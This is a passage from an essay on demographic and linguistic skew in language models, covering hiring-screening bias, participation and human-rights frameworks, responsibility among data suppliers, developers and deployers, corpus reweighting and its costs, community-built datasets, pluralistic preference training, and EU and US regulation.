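Whether these preferences are unfair is disputed. Gao and colleagues argue that a screening tool should favour nobody. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) calls the pattern "prosocial overcorrection" but notes that some researchers would see it as a remedy. Field experiments give that view some support, since employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified White applicants. If software favours Black applicants by 8% and a human manager then discriminates at that rate, they still get about 73% as many positive responses as White applicants (1.08 × 0.68).

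But a remedy should have a stated purpose and size, and nobody seems to have chosen either for this preference. It may help an applicant who has never faced discrimination at the expense of one who has. It also changes with wording that has nothing to do with past injustice. In *Linguistic Triggers*, Gemma 3 scored non-White candidates up to 2.03 points higher than White ones when the job advert used inclusive language, while Mistral scored them 1.27 points lower when the advert stressed cultural fit.

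These results are about hiring, so they provide little direct evidence about medical or legal answers. Still, they are good evidence that a minority's small share of the training text doesn't always lead to worse treatment.

### Participation and human rights

All four output standards apply to the finished answer, and none gives the affected community a say in it. Mor addresses this with the philosopher Nancy Fraser's principle of parity of participation, under which justice requires social arrangements that let everyone take part in social life as peers. Mor applies all three parts of Fraser's theory to speakers of languages that digital technology serves badly.

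Distribution concerns resources, including how much text a model can process. Software that divides text into tokens often splits Tamil and Thai words into more pieces than English ones, so a model with a fixed token limit can process less of a Tamil document. Recognition concerns status, which is unequal when a Tamil speaker has to switch to the dominant group's language, English, to get good answers. Representation concerns who has a say in decisions. Mor notes that organizations focused on language seem to have been absent from the talks on the Council of Europe's AI treaty, and that AI companies offer speakers few ways to complain about poor performance. Fraser's principle that everyone affected should have a voice implies that speakers outside the United States should also have a say in American rules for American AI companies.

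This framework identifies a problem that the output standards miss. A company could produce excellent Tamil answers and withdraw them the next year without consulting anyone. The framework is less helpful for settling conflicts, such as how much a company should spend on Tamil instead of Hausa. It also doesn't settle who speaks for a community. Mor acknowledges that the people who write online in a marginalized language may belong to its stronger subgroups, and that women, gay people and disabled people can go unheard.

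Mor derives legal duties from the right to equality. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights bars states from distinguishing by race, sex or language in the rights it protects, and it gives linguistic minorities the right to use their own language. A companion covenant includes a right to benefit from scientific progress, and both bind the states that have ratified them. Mor concludes that states should pay for more diverse datasets, support tests in more languages and give speakers a role in making policy. This is a broad reading, since the covenants prohibit discrimination but don't mention chatbots. A government could reasonably reply that it has no duty to make a private product work equally well in every language.

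Under the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, endorsed in 2011, companies should look for harm their products may do to human rights, reduce it and give people a way to complain. Large companies are expected to do more. Meta, Microsoft and Apple have adopted the principles, which aren't legally binding. National laws on bias and neutrality can be stricter.

### Who is answerable

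Responsibility could fall on the organizations that supply the data, the developers that train the models, or the organizations that use them, such as hospitals and employers. Price says it is far from clear who should lead the effort to fix biased medical AI. A sensible test is to ask who could have foreseen the harm and prevented it at a reasonable cost.

Data suppliers usually have the least responsibility under this test. Common Crawl can't know whether its pages will train a medical adviser or a spam filter, and it can't collect text that nobody has put online, but it can describe what its archive lacks. A supplier that sells a dataset for medical use should do more, because it knows the purpose.

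Developers choose the filters, the raters and the example answers. Wang, Shen and Thaler point out that human discrimination in hiring is concentrated among a minority of employers, so regulators can deal with it firm by firm. They found the same patterns in models from every developer they tested, so an employer might not avoid them by changing supplier. This is a good reason to hold developers responsible for the general behaviour of their models. However, Gao and colleagues found large differences between models, so employers can't blame the technology as a whole if they choose a bad model.

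Deployers know most about the people affected. A clinic in California with many Hmong patients can check whether its chatbot mentions their risk of cervical cancer, while the developer may never have considered the question. An employer writes the job advert and decides whether a person reviews rejected applications. But a small clinic can't retrain the model and may not have the staff to test it, so the developer needs to disclose what it has and hasn't tested.

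Courts are starting to consider how far responsibility extends to suppliers. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, whose screening software many large employers use, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling doesn't decide whether the software discriminated, but it means that a company that supplies such software can face a lawsuit even though its customers make the hiring decisions.

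## Changing the data, the training and the rules

To reduce skew, a developer can change the text a model learns from, how it trains the model on people's ratings, or how the chatbot responds to questions. Each change addresses only some of the causes. For example, more text about Samoan law would help a model state a Samoan deadline correctly, but the model could still assume that anyone writing in English lives in the United States.

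### Reweighting the corpus

Reweighting means drawing on a small group's text more often than its size alone would warrant. It acts on the model's default, because pretraining pushes a model to match the proportions in its training text. The usual rule is

share of group i = nᵢ^α ÷ Σ nⱼ^α

where n is the amount of text each group has and the power α lies between 0 and 1. *Dolphin-CN-Dialect* (2026) applies this rule to recordings of Chinese dialects. At a power of 1, every group keeps its natural share, and at 0 all groups get equal shares. Suppose that three groups have 90, 9 and 1 billion tokens of text and that the training run uses 100 billion tokens:

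| Power | Largest group | Middle group | Smallest group | Passes over the smallest group's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 80% | 16% | 3% | 3.4 |
| 0.3 | 57% | 28% | 15% | 15 |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33 |

At a power of 0.3, training repeats the smallest group's text about 15 times and leaves out more than a third of the largest group's.

Even a mild power can make a large difference to small languages. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) describes a mix of eleven languages used in South-East Asia that would naturally be 94.3% English. A power of about 0.83 lowered the English share to 89.7%, which nearly doubled the combined share of the other ten. The Japanese project LLM-jp made Japanese its priority, so it collected Japanese text as broadly as it could and then tested different weights for the parts of its corpus (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, *LLM-jp-4 Technical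 Report*, 2026).

Sampling at a low temperature can undo the correction. If each group's text gives a different answer to a question, and the model matches the corrected frequencies, then sampling at temperature T produces answers in proportion to n^(α/T). With a power α of 0.5 and a temperature of 0.5, the original 90/9/1 split returns exactly. No power above 0 changes which group is largest, so a model that always picks the most likely answer will still pick the largest group's.

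### What reweighting costs

*Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), the report on a small model built mainly for Russian, tested the rule on Wikipedia text. The table shows perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss, so lower is better:

| Language | Natural sampling | Power 0.7 | Power 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.37 | 7.47 | 8.42 |
| Russian | 5.68 | 5.86 | 6.01 |
| Arabic | 6.17 | 6.05 | 5.88 |
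| Bulgarian | 6.59 | 6.30 | 5.92 |
| "Te" (probably Telugu), the smallest | 3.86 | 3.55 | 3.22 |

The milder setting seems like a good trade-off, since it improved results in the smallest language by 8% and worsened those in English by 1.4%. The Gamayun team kept natural sampling anyway because it cared most about English and Russian. A team that gave more weight to smaller languages could reasonably have chosen the milder setting based on the same results.

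Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, found a larger drop in English scores. They fixed English at 40% of the text and varied only how the other languages shared the rest. With 25 other languages, the model trained with natural sampling scored 50.1% on English benchmarks, and the one trained with a power of 0.3 scored 43.2%. They suggest that English benefits from text in related languages such as German and French, which make up less of the data at the lower power. This can't be the whole explanation, because the two models predicted ordinary English text about equally well (losses of 2.678 and 2.675).

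In another, more encouraging experiment, they gave a model 90 billion tokens in other languages and added English until it made up 60% of the mix. Its performance in those languages hardly fell, so a model can learn a smaller language well from an English-heavy corpus if it gets enough text in that language. But a model that is fluent in a language can still default to another country's answers. The models that gave American answers to Korean questions in Mor-Lan and colleagues' test could write Korean well.

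When a group has little text, a larger share means more repetition. An earlier study found that up to about four passes over a dataset are as good as new text, after which the benefit shrinks, according to *Repetition Mismatch* (2026). That figure assumes that all of the text repeats. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, ran more than 2,000 training runs in which scarce text, such as a limited supply of German, repeated while the English stayed fresh. The best number of passes rose to 15 or 20. They estimate what the repeated text is worth with

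effective text = unique text × [1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁))]

where r is the number of passes and r₁ is a constant fitted to the results. If r₁ were 10, then 15 passes would be worth about 8.5 passes' worth of new text, and no amount of repetition could be worth more than 11.

On these figures, a power of 0.3 in the three-group example is just about workable. But the study's models had at most 805 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the larger ones overfit sooner, meaning that they memorized the scarce text and got worse at predicting new text of the same kind. With 50 million tokens of German, the best share for German was 9.5% in the smallest model and 1.9% in one about five times as large. According to the full title of *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token, overfit even more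 to repeated data.

Small trial runs can also mislead developers, which is the main warning of *Repetition Mismatch*. Suppose a language has a billion tokens of text and makes up 5% of the training mix. A trial run of 10 billion tokens would use only half of that text, without repeating any. A full run of 10 trillion tokens would go over all of it 500 times.

Capping the number of passes avoids the worst of this. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) divides the training budget equally among languages but stops repeating a language's text after a fixed number of passes. With a limit of four passes, the three groups in the example would get 4%, 36% and 60% of the budget. Chung and colleagues found that this worked better than the power rule. The Gamayun team tried a six-pass limit and got the worst English result of its four methods, with no gain for the smallest language.

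Relaxing the filters may be a better option than repeating what they let through. Sedova and colleagues compared a model trained repeatedly on the top 1% of a web corpus by quality with one trained on the top 10%. By 30 billion tokens, the model trained on the broader selection had a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the other. A developer with few pages in African American English should therefore check what its classifier discarded before repeating the remainder 15 times. Rescoring takes little compute by the standards of the field. When the LLM-jp team replaced a quality classifier for licensing reasons, scoring 24.5 billion documents took 128 processors about a day and a half. The discarded pages may really be bad, however. Foroutan and colleagues blame noisy text in very small languages for much of the harm that reweighting did in their larger mixes.

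Supporting more languages at the same quality also takes a bigger model. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) estimates from 774 training experiments that covering four times as many languages takes 2.74 times as much text and a model 1.4 times the size, which together require about 3.8 times the computing power. Each language needs about a third less text, because training on one language partly helps the model with others.

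The strongest evidence for aggressive reweighting comes from speech recognition. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which covers more than 1,600 languages, reports that keeping each language's natural share of the training data worked by far the worst for languages with little data, and that giving every language an equal share worked best overall. This is weak evidence about the content of a chatbot's answers, though, because a transcription system only has to write down what someone said.

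Reweighting does little to reduce stereotypes, because a repeated passage carries the same associations each time. Even changing the sources had only weak and irregular effects in tests by Yahia and colleagues. Developers also usually reweight by language, which does not help Black Americans or Nigerians who write in standard English.

### Corpora and models that communities build

A community can build its own AI system instead of asking for more representation in someone else's. Onyx Impact, an American nonprofit, launched the mobile app of its chatbot Aisha in June 2026. According to AFRO, the organization describes Aisha's perspective as "Black forward, but not exclusive". Golden reports in *Aisha AI Plans to Be the Next Game Changer for Black Journalist* that the organization's founder, Esosa Osa, wanted a tool built on Black history and Black news because she thought existing AI was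 harming Black communities.

Most of what is distinctive about Aisha seems to come from the parts of the system added after pretraining. The Washington Informer reports that its developers train it on simulated conversations, that its web searches favour Black media outlets, and that it passes harder questions to Anthropic's Claude. This is much cheaper than pretraining a model, but answers to the hardest questions still depend partly on a general model's training data. The developers' technical chief said the choice of outlets is how they "guarantee" that they don't misinform people. Favouring Black outlets helps if mainstream outlets neglect a subject, but it can't guarantee accuracy, because Black newspapers make mistakes too.

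At a demonstration, Osa asked Aisha and ChatGPT how to talk to her son about the police. Both gave advice on how to behave, and the main difference was that Aisha assumed the user was Black. That default will suit most of its intended users, who no longer have to explain their background first. When asked what to have for dinner, Aisha suggested jerk chicken with rice and peas, a Jamaican dish. A Black user from Minnesota or Lagos might find that as presumptuous as a general chatbot's assumptions. Demonstrations can't show whether Aisha's medical or legal answers are more accurate than ChatGPT's. That would require testing both on the same medical and legal questions.

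Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected its own data. It held a competition in which about 2,500 people read phrases aloud, and gathered 310 hours of labelled speech in ten days, as Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2022. That was enough to train a working speech recognizer for Māori, a language that large companies had neglected. Small collections can also be useful for text. In *Small Data? No Problem!* (2021), Kelechi Ogueji, Yuxin Zhu and Jimmy Lin trained a model on less than a gigabyte of text in 11 African languages, and it competed well with much larger multilingual models at tasks such as recognizing names. The model could classify text but not hold a conversation, and a modern chatbot needs far more data.

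Te Hiku releases its data under a licence that treats the broadcaster as a guardian of the data and requires uses to benefit Māori. The licence is an example of data sovereignty, the principle that a community should control who collects, holds and uses data about it. In 2019, Indigenous researchers set out a widely cited version, the CARE principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics.

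The principle answers the serious objection that collecting more minority data may leave the community with the risks while others get the benefit. In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave blood for diabetes research. Researchers later used it to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins, and Arizona State University settled the resulting claims in 2010. For some groups, surveillance is an even greater danger. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that Chinese authorities were collecting voice samples, including in Xinjiang, and developing a system to identify targeted voices in phone calls. Better speech technology for Uyghur could help patients talk to doctors, but it could also help police monitor those conversations.

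Community control also has drawbacks. A model can't learn from text that its developer isn't allowed to use, so a community that refuses every request will probably keep getting poor answers. Restrictive licences also conflict with openness. LLM-jp uses only data that outsiders can obtain or recreate, so that they can verify its work, and this would probably rule out a corpus reserved for approved projects. National control also differs from community control. LLM-jp calls its models "sovereign", but its pretraining corpus covers Japanese, English, Chinese and Korean, and Ainu, the language of Japan's Indigenous people, isn't listed.

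### Keeping groups' ratings apart

Changes to post-training can address the harm that comes from pooling everyone's ratings into one reward. A developer can fit a separate reward for each group and then choose how to combine them. Suppose 80% of raters belong to one group and 20% to another, and they value three answers like this on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Answer | Larger group | Smaller group | Average over raters | Worse-off group |
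|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A chatbot trained to maximize average satisfaction gives answer A, while one trained to satisfy the worse-off group as much as possible gives C, which both groups find acceptable. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used the latter rule in *MaxMin-RLHF* and reported that it raised accuracy for minority groups by over 33% without hurting the majority. Their groups were artificial and had conflicting tastes in style, so real disagreements over history or religion could be harder to reconcile. The rule also ignores group size, so if no compromise like C existed, a group of 1% would get its preferred answer half the time.

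A simpler change is to keep raters' disagreement in the training data instead of replacing it with the majority's answer. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and fine-tuned models on those ratings in several ways. Preserving disagreement reduced toxic output about 53% more than majority voting did. Less toxicity is good for groups that are often targets of abuse, but it is a narrow measure of whether a model represents their views.

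Recruiting varied raters won't help much if the answers they see are all alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. A rater who wants family put before personal freedom can't express that preference if both candidate answers favour freedom. The researchers therefore prompted a model to produce deliberately different candidates, which made it significantly easier to train models on the differences between people. The same lack of variety explains why Bhatia and colleagues found that standard preference data barely changed a model's values.

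The main difficulty is recruiting enough raters. Estimating to within 5 percentage points what share of a group prefers an answer takes nearly 400 raters from that group, whether it is half the population or 1% of it. Covering twenty groups would take almost 8,000 raters, and a random sample of that size would include only about 80 members of a 1% group. The developer must also decide which groups to recognize.

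Separate ratings raise a further problem if the chatbot gives different users different answers, because it must then be told each user's group or infer it. Stating the group in the prompt is a poor substitute for the ratings. In a 2026 test by Occhipinti and colleagues, doing so made post-trained models match Black raters less closely.

### Asking, looking up and checking

The easiest way to correct a wrong default is to ask where the user lives. Wang and Suresh recommend that a chatbot do this when a question depends on local rules and the user hasn't named a place. If it has to answer at once, it should begin by stating which country's rules it is using, or briefly compare a few. For the woman from Chengdu asking about unemployment insurance in Ohio, one extra message would be enough for the model to replace China's rules with Ohio's, provided it knows them.

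Frequent questions are annoying, and Wang and Suresh note that they may burden newcomers most, who often don't know the official terms. A sensible rule is to ask when the chance of a wrong assumption times the harm it would do exceeds the trouble of answering. That would justify asking before giving an appeal deadline, but not before giving a phone code. Nobody has yet shown that users notice labels such as "this describes US law" and act on them; Wang and Suresh leave that to future studies. Companies can also cancel the benefit by accident, since models almost stopped comparing several countries when their instructions demanded a single answer.

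Retrieval addresses a different weakness, the scarcity of facts about small groups and places, but it is only as good as the collection it searches. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested commercial research tools that look up American cases before answering. The tools made fewer errors than GPT-4 alone but still gave false or unsupported answers between 17% and 33% of the time, even though the United States has more legal text online than any other country. A tool for Samoan or Navajo law would have much less to retrieve, and a general web search could return American pages and bring back the skew.

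Some developers go further and have several models check a diagnosis in turn. Xing and Gouliev (2025), in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, compared five models on ten emergency cases, changing only the patient's race, and recorded how highly each model ranked the three diagnoses that experts considered most important. They then built a system around DeepSeek V3, the model whose rankings differed least between races. One component searched the web and drafted a list of diagnoses. Another revised the list, giving 90% of the weight to a library of real cases with experts' diagnoses. The average difference in rank between races fell from 0.26 to 0.16 places.

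The problem was small, and the change reduced it only slightly. DeepSeek V3 had no statistically significant differences between races before the change and one in 60 comparisons after it, when chance alone would produce about three. If the library contained the test cases, the system was also partly looking up the answers, and the patient's race wouldn't affect an answer that was looked up. Xing and Gouliev didn't test whether the diagnoses became more accurate for any group, and each extra step adds cost and delay.

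In their other experiment, they instructed the same five models to write patient cases that followed the real racial distribution of each disease and avoided stereotypes. Every model departed significantly from that distribution for all ten diseases. A medical teacher would do better to have ordinary software draw each patient's race at random from the true rates and then ask the model to write the case. This takes almost no effort and doesn't rely on the model to get the proportions right.

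### Laws that require fairer systems

Legislators can require developers and users to check models for skew. The European Union's AI Act goes furthest in regulating data. For systems it classes as high-risk, Article 10 requires training data to be relevant, to be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on, and to take account of where the system will operate. Developers must also look for biases that could endanger health or lead to discrimination. Xing and Gouliev list further duties, such as record-keeping, risk management and human oversight.

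The high-risk category includes emergency triage, emergency call dispatch, tools that help judges interpret the law, and many medical devices. It generally leaves out general-purpose chatbots that tenants or patients consult at home, although much of the evidence of skew concerns that use. Making data "representative" may also do little for very small groups, because a group that is 1% of a hospital's patients could properly be 1% of the data.

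None of these data duties applies yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as triage and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Supporters of the delay argued that companies couldn't comply before the technical standards were ready. Critics replied that hospitals and courts would keep adopting the systems in the meantime.

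American health law puts more of the duty on the organizations that use the tools. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule required hospitals and insurers, from May 2025, to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use traits such as race, sex or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Supporters like this approach because a hospital knows its own patients. But many hospitals can't inspect a vendor's model, and a language model can pick up a patient's background from a name or a turn of phrase. The law also doesn't cover discrimination based on housing or income, although these produced some of the largest differences in the medical audits.

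Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, including those about health care, jobs and legal services. It expressly allowed the use of AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Supporters argued that a rejected applicant can rarely tell that software was the reason, so the duty has to apply before anyone complains. Businesses objected that "reasonable care" was vague and that compliance would be expensive for small firms. In August 2025, legislators postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026 to allow time to rewrite the law. Illinois passed a narrower law, in effect since January 2026, that bars employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect.

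### The federal order against "woke AI"

Federal policy has moved in the opposite direction. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, historically accurate and ideologically neutral. The order says neutrality rules out manipulating answers in favour of "dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. A second order, in December 2025, set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. That order singled out Colorado's law, arguing that its ban on unequal effects might force models to produce false results.

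The order turns the falsification objection into policy, and its supporters can point to real failures, such as Gemini's images of racially diverse Nazis. They also argue that the government shouldn't pay for a product that slants its answers. Critics reply that the order lets officials decide which views count as ideology, and that companies may drop useful corrections for all their customers to keep federal contracts.

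The order conflicts less with anti-discrimination law over facts than over values. Telling a Hmong woman about her risk of cervical cancer complies with both, as does giving a Canadian the Canadian tax rules. A developer that adjusts its model so that fictional chief executives match the population faces a harder choice, because one regulator might see the change as a remedy for skew and another as the ideological manipulation that the order forbids. The order allows such judgments when the user asks for them, and it lets vendors show compliance by disclosing their hidden instructions or test results. The EU separately requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Having both kinds of disclosure for the same model would make it easier to trace a skewed answer to its cause.
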